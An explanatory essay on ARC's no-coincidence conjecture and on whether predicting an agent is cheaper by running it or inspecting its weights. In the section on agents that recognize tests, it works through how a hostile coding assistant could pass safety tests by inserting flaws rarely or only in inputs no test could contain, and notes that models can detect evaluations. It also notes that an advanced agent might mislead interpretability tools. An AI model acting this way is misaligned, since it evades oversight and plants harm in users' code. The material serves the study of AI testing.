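A reader might do much better with a hint about what to look for. ARC researchers conjecture that a short hint is always enough to explain a sufficiently surprising property of a circuit. They build on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

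The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) makes this precise using reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone. Such a circuit C turns 3n bits into 3n bits. It has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier that receives C and a string of advice, and that meets two conditions:

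- For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice makes it accept.

Property P would be an extremely unlikely coincidence in a random circuit. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of the 30-bit strings, each of these inputs has a chance of about one in 1,024 of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. The expected number of such outputs is about 1,024, and the probability of getting none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But some structured circuits do have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the zeros at the end into ones, and the advice could consist of this explanation.

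Running the circuit is no help when n is large, because finding an input that violates P takes about 2ⁿ runs, even for a random circuit. ARC chose the property partly for this reason. An earlier version concerned circuits that output 1 on every input, and a verifier could have passed by running the circuit a few times and ignoring the advice.

The advice is weaker than a proof because the verifier may accept some circuits that lack property P. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern has about a 37% chance of having P, so it would be no great coincidence if it did. The verifier must accept every circuit that has P, even by chance, so it may have to accept all circuits of this kind.

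If the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false. Any ordinary circuit with n inputs can be converted into a reversible one that leaves its last n bits unchanged when the ordinary circuit outputs 1 and flips them when it outputs 0. The reversible circuit has property P if and only if the ordinary one never outputs 1, so deciding whether a circuit has property P is coNP-hard. The conjecture avoids this problem by requiring the verifier to reject only 99% of random circuits.

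There is little evidence for the conjecture. Neyman, an ARC researcher, reported experiments in which small reversible circuits with property P had very obvious structure, but small circuits have little room for hidden structure. ARC also assumes that random reversible circuits behave like random permutations, which cryptographers conjecture is true of deep enough circuits. Hilton wrote that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if random circuits had property P too often, because the property would no longer be surprising.

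ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. ARC has said that a disproof, however, might make it lose faith that neural networks can be explained in the way it hopes. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a post from March 2025, shows that with a plausible extra assumption the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, so refuting any of these would refute either the conjecture or the assumption.

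Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose using neural networks instead of reversible circuits. It is easier to judge how surprising a pattern is if a random network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, because we can then multiply their probabilities. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that wide random networks have this property exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard normal distribution. ReLU's average is about 0.4, so it doesn't meet this condition unless we subtract that average from its output.

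Even if the conjecture is true, finding the advice could take exponentially long. The "train and explain" version of ARC's matching sampling principle is meant to avoid this problem.

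## Is inspecting an agent costlier than running it?

The hardness theorems seem to settle how the being in Newcomb's problem should make its predictions. A forward pass is cheap, while many questions about the same weights may take exponential time to answer. So it looks as if the being should run the agent instead of inspecting it. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Predicting an agent's choice from its weights means answering a hard question.
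2. The worst-case theorems apply to the agent at hand.
3. Running the agent takes little computation.
4. Running the agent answers the same question.

These premises can't all be true of the same question. Anyone who has the weights can also run the agent, so if a few runs answer a question, that question isn't hard to answer from the weights. The argument sounds convincing because "what will the agent do?" can refer to every possible situation when we call prediction hard, and to a single situation when we say that running the agent takes little compute.

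Inspecting might still cost more than running for some predictions. To find out which, we have to test the premises on particular cases.

### One run for each thing the agent might see

The being makes the offer, so it can know what the agent will see. The second box is closed and looks the same whether or not it contains $1 million, so the agent receives the same input in both cases. The being runs the agent once on that input and uses the result to decide whether to put the money in the box. The theorems about many inputs don't apply, because the being needs to know the agent's choice on only one.

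If the agent reasons before it chooses, one run takes many passes. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) notes that the player must have ample time to think after the being has set up the boxes, since earlier thoughts could influence the prediction. The being therefore can't wait to read the agent's opening sentences and guess the rest. Unless there is a shortcut, it must run a copy of the agent through all of the reasoning in advance, which takes as much computation as the agent will use.

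In a well-known variant of the problem, both boxes are transparent. The agent may now see a full second box or an empty one, and it may respond differently to each. Suppose the being wants to fill the box if the agent will in fact take only that box, and to leave it empty if the agent will take both. Two runs, one for each observation, show which of four cases the being faces:

| Choice on seeing a full box | Choice on seeing an empty box | How the being can be right |
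|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | Fill it |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | Leave it empty |
| One box | Both boxes | Either way |
| Both boxes | One box | It can't |

An agent of the last kind makes every prediction wrong, however much computation the being has. The usual versions of the problem avoid this. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), the being puts the money in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. One run of the agent is then enough, because the agent's response to an empty box doesn't affect what the being should do.

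A predictor who knows that the agent will make one of k observations needs to run the agent at most k times. If the sum in the first box can take 1,000 values and the offer can be in any of 20 languages, that is at most 20,000 runs.

General claims about an agent, such as "it would take one box however the choice is described", can be computationally hard to check. Suppose a description has 100 yes-or-no details, such as whether it mentions the being's past record. An agent could take both boxes if these details satisfy a certain 3-SAT formula, and only the second box if they don't. Running the agent once is enough to predict its choice for any given description, but checking the general claim requires determining whether the formula has a solution.

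The being in Newcomb's problem doesn't need the general claim, but a firm that releases an agent to the public may well need it, because the firm can't know what people will type. Prediction is hard for the firm, but running the agent instead would also take an enormous amount of computation, since there are 2¹⁰⁰ descriptions to try.

### Who built the agent

The worst-case theorems don't show how hard a particular agent is to analyse, and neither does its size, as the verification competition found.

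The builder's motives may be a better guide to how hard an agent is to inspect. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) imagine that Bob sends a robot to deal with Alice. If their interests conflict, Bob may obscure the robot's design. If he wants Alice to trust him, he may make the robot easy to understand or pay part of the cost of her analysis.

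In Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes only one box profits if the being can tell that it will. Someone who builds an agent to take both boxes would therefore want to disguise it as a one-boxer, and could use techniques from the hardness proofs to do so. The disguise could fool a being that inspects the agent, but not one that runs it on the exact input. A being that relied on inspection could respond by leaving the opaque box empty for every agent it failed to understand, which would give builders a reason to make their agents easy to analyse.

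### When the predictor doesn't know the exact input

Running an agent predicts its choice only if the input is right, and small differences in the input can change the choice. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) reports how often seven language models adopted a default value mentioned in the prompt. Four of the models mostly rejected an indefensible default under one wording, but three of those four mostly adopted it after a trivial rewording.

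*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) compared how often models chose a safe option over a gamble when the question mentioned gains and when it mentioned losses. Even when the models could look up more information, the rates differed by 28 to 66 percentage points for two of the six. All six models answer without reasoning first, and another 2026 study found that models that do reason first are largely insensitive to this kind of wording.

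A predictor that tests an agent with one description of the boxes and then uses another could therefore be wrong. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor can easily avoid this by settling the wording before the test. A predictor that can't control the wording can run the agent on a sample of wordings, but then it learns only how often the agent makes each choice.

### Agents that recognize tests

The agent may also respond to the difference between the test and the real situation. An agent that could tell when it was in the being's simulation might take one box there and both boxes in reality, and leave with $1,001,000.

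Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models which were which and scored each record by how many versions of the question led the model to call it a test. If we pick one record of each kind at random and count ties as half, the test gets the higher score 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did best in its family. Part of the signal came from the style of the model that produced each record, and Li and colleagues partly corrected for this.

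These figures measure whether models can recognize a test, not whether they think about it unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. The evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

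Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, work out what an agent would do if it chose its behaviour strategically. In their example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 test tasks. If the company never catches the assistant inserting a security flaw, it uses the assistant for 10,000 real tasks. The value of the tests depends on what a hostile assistant can tell about its situation:

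- An assistant that inserts flaws at random in 1% of all tasks, whatever the consequences, passes with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000.
- An assistant that recognizes every test always passes, and can then insert 10,000 flaws.
- An assistant that can't tell tests from real tasks has to choose one probability p for both. If it gains only from flaws in real tasks, it does best to maximize (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p, which gives p = 1/1,001. It passes about 37% of the time and then inserts about ten flaws.

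The last result depends on the assistant's payoffs. The more general formula implies that if doing a real task honestly is worth even 1/1,001 as much to the assistant as inserting a flaw, its best policy is never to insert one. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) likewise finds that if failing a test ends the game, repeated tests give even a misaligned agent a reason to behave well most of the time.

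An assistant can defeat tests without reliably recognizing them. Suppose 5% of real tasks contain something that no test could contain, such as a reference to this morning's news. If the assistant inserts flaws only in those tasks, it will pass every test, no matter how many are run.

An agent's only evidence about its situation is its input. If the simulated input exactly matches the real one, a network that makes no random choices will do the same thing both times. The agent's ability to recognize a test is therefore a problem only for a being that doesn't know the exact input. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson concludes that a player who can't tell whether they are the original or the being's simulation may be the simulation, in which case their choice affects the contents of the box in an ordinary causal way.

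Inspecting can help when the inputs do differ. A linear probe is a weighted sum of hidden neurons' outputs that researchers fit to detect some property. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models it studied, with scores above 70% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes another experiment, in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests. They then adjusted its internal activations, which made it behave during a test as it did with real users.

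Both methods count as inspecting, and neither takes much computation. A probe on 2,000 neurons adds about 4,000 operations to a pass that takes two billion. The probe comes with no guarantee, and Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues warn that an advanced agent might learn to mislead interpretability tools as well.

### Random choices

Language models usually sample each token at random from the probabilities the forward pass computes. A predictor that knows the random numbers in advance can still determine the token by running the model once. Without them, it can determine at best the probability of each possible token.

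If the agent answers with a single token, one pass gives the exact probability of each answer, because the network outputs those probabilities. If the agent reasons first, the exact probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning the agent might write, so a predictor has to estimate it from repeated runs. Inspecting the weights can't reveal more than these probabilities either, so any predictor will be wrong half of the time about an agent that lets a fair coin decide.

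### What each question costs

The comparison between running and inspecting depends on the question. The table is for an agent that has 10⁹ weights and decides in one pass, on a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second:

| Question | By running | By inspecting |
|---|---|---|
| What does it choose on one known input? | 1 pass: 2 × 10⁹ operations, 2 microseconds | About 10⁹ operations just to read the weights |
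| How often does it take both boxes, to within one percentage point? | 18,400 passes: 3.7 × 10¹³ operations, 0.04 seconds | Faster than sampling for some wide random networks, but no guarantee for trained ones |
| Does it take both boxes less than once in a million times? | 3 million passes without a case: 6 × 10¹⁵ operations, 6 seconds | No guarantee; small transformers needed the equivalent of about 100,000 passes for rough estimates |
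| Does it take both boxes on any 100-bit input? | 1.3 × 10³⁰ passes: 2.5 × 10³⁹ operations, 8 × 10¹⁶ years | Exponential in the worst case under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but sometimes quick |

The sample sizes for estimating the frequency and testing for the rare event give 95% confidence. If the agent reasons for 10,000 tokens, each run takes 10,000 times as long. Running it on one known input then takes 0.02 seconds, estimating the frequency takes six minutes, and testing for the rare event takes 17 hours.

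Inspecting an agent has little advantage over running it on one known input. A method that works for any weights has to read nearly every weight that could affect the output, so it can save at most about half of the operations in a forward pass. Running the agent is also clearly better for common behaviours, because sampling takes little compute and its error bounds hold for every network.

Inspecting could save the most work on a claim about all 100-bit inputs, because there are far too many to run. A verifier that needed a billion case splits, each taking as much work as 1,000 passes, would finish in 23 days. Nobody has verified a broad claim about a network of this size, and the Black-Box Hypothesis implies that no verifier can be fast on every network. But an inspector can always fall back on trying every input, so the best method that uses the weights never takes much more computation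 here than running the network. The four-premise argument therefore has the comparison backwards for the questions that the hardness theorems are about.

### Inspecting once and predicting many times

An inspector can do some of the work once and reuse the results. If this initial work takes C operations and reduces the number needed for each prediction from R to r, it saves operations overall after C/(R − r) predictions.

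Suppose an agent reasons for 10,000 tokens, but a probe can predict its choice from its hidden neurons after 100 tokens. Fitting the probe might take 10,000 complete runs as examples. Each prediction then saves 99% of a run, so the probe saves compute overall only after about 10,100 predictions. A predictor that plays Newcomb's problem once would use less compute by running the agent in full.

Large interpretability projects require far more resources. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is a free collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools for five sizes of the language model Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To produce it, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly two million times the size of the largest model at two bytes per parameter. The tools have over a trillion parameters, more than 20 times as many as the five models combined.

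*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes such collections as needing a lot of compute compared with probes. Tools that span several layers need especially large amounts, because a naive program performs a number of operations proportional to the square of the number of layers. The team made this roughly proportional to the number of layers by skipping inactive features.

The paper doesn't give the total number of operations for its release, but there is a figure for the original Gemma Scope, which covered the earlier Gemma 2 models. According to *Gemma Scope*, an online summary, that release took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so this is at least 6 × 10²². The agent with a billion weights and 10,000 tokens of reasoning could make three billion decisions with that many operations. If none of them showed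 a certain behaviour, we could be 95% confident that it occurs less than once in a billion decisions.

This comparison is unfair to Gemma Scope in some ways. Most of the models it covers are larger than this agent, and researchers anywhere can use the tools to study many behaviours. Some of the work can also be reused when the model changes. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues started from the autoencoders for the original versions and trained them a little further.

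But a dictionary of features doesn't predict anything until someone works out which features matter. McDougall and colleagues say there is no agreed way to measure the quality of a sparse autoencoder. In its post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team says it has made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority, though it still wants people to apply them to practical problems such as debugging strange behaviour. So we can't yet say how many predictions would make up for the computation needed to build the dictionary.

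The work of proving something about an agent is easiest to spread when the agent has many copies. If a predictor has proved that one agent never takes both boxes and then meets another agent, it can compare their files in about a billion steps, fewer than a single forward pass takes. If the weights and the program are identical, the proof also holds for the second agent on every input. Establishing this by running the two agents side by side would take 2¹⁰⁰ tests.

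Running an agent also involves one-off computation, which can be spread across repeated situations just as well as the one-off computation of inspecting it. For example, a being that makes exactly the same offer to a million copies of an agent needs to run the agent only once.

### Games in which prediction has a price

The predictor in Newcomb's problem always makes its prediction, however much effort that takes. If predicting reduced its payoff, it might sometimes act without predicting, and the other player might count on that. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, analyse games in which one player can give up some payoff to learn exactly what the other will do.

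In the main example, Alice is deciding whether to trust an AI assistant from a company called Bobble to manage her $100,000. If the assistant is honest, Alice and Bobble share a profit of $50,000. If not, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. When Alice can't predict what the assistant will do, she expects it to cheat and doesn't use it. But if Bobble shares enough of the code, Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the assistant.

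If Alice always paid, Bobble would always be honest. But then Alice would be tempted to save the $7,000, and Bobble would be tempted to cheat. The game has an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by switching strategy, with these probabilities:

- Bobble cheats 7% of the time. Trusting blindly then costs Alice an average of 7% of $100,000, which is exactly the price of a simulation.
- Alice simulates five times out of six and trusts blindly the rest of the time. Cheating then earns Bobble an average of $150,000/6 = $25,000, the same as honesty.

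On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000, while both get nothing if she walks away. (Walking away remains an equilibrium too, because if Alice expects Bobble to cheat almost every time, she has no reason to pay for a simulation.)

When the price of simulation falls within the range below $20,000, Bobble cheats less, but Alice simulates just as often as before. Her rate has to keep Bobble indifferent between honesty and cheating, and the price doesn't affect Bobble's payoffs. If the price drops to $1,000, she still simulates five times out of six, and Bobble cheats only 1% of the time. Above $20,000, simulation is no longer worthwhile and Alice walks away.

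Prediction can also hurt both players. Suppose two people could start a profitable business together, but one of them has to protect the money with a four-letter password. If the other can easily work out the password by simulating the first, the first expects theft and refuses to join, so neither profits. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that it is coNP-hard in general to decide whether simulation creates a new equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as every old one.

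Their analysis assumes that simulation reveals the agent's exact action, including the result of any random choice. The 2024 paper by Kovařík and colleagues examines the case where simulation reveals only the probability of each action. Its results also apply to other methods of prediction, so the resources spent on prediction could be those needed to inspect the agent.

In the trust game of the 2024 paper, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000 if Bob's robot is honest, and Alice loses $100,000 to Bob if it isn't. A robot that is honest 99% of the time is still worth trusting, so Bob has no reason to send one that is always honest. He can lower its honesty to 100/120, or about 83%, where Alice breaks even by trusting it. But then she can't recover the cost of simulating the robot, so she won't pay for it. Without simulation, Bob has no reason to be honest, so Alice declines to play.

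Alice and Bob cooperate again if Alice can also choose to trust Bob partially. Partial trust earns each of them $10,000 if the robot is honest, and Alice loses only $25,000 if it cheats. If the robot is honest less than about 88% of the time, partial trust is better for Alice than full trust, but it earns Bob less. Bob therefore mostly sends a robot that is just honest enough for full trust, and both players profit if simulation costs little.

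When two programs can examine each other, running the other program may not work at all. If each simulates the other before it acts, the simulated copies start their own simulations, and the process never ends. Reading the other program's code instead avoids this problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. Suppose two firms would both profit from keeping prices high, but each could gain by undercutting the other. Each can submit a program that keeps its price high if the other program's code is identical to its own, and cuts it otherwise. Neither firm can then gain by submitting a different program, because the other firm's program would cut its price.

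Two programs can also simulate each other if the simulation has some chance of stopping. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), the players watch a simulation of their own encounter before they act. The simulated players do the same, and so on, with a small chance at each level that the simulation fails and the nesting ends. This is equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, so the threat of future retaliation can sustain cooperation even though the players meet only once.
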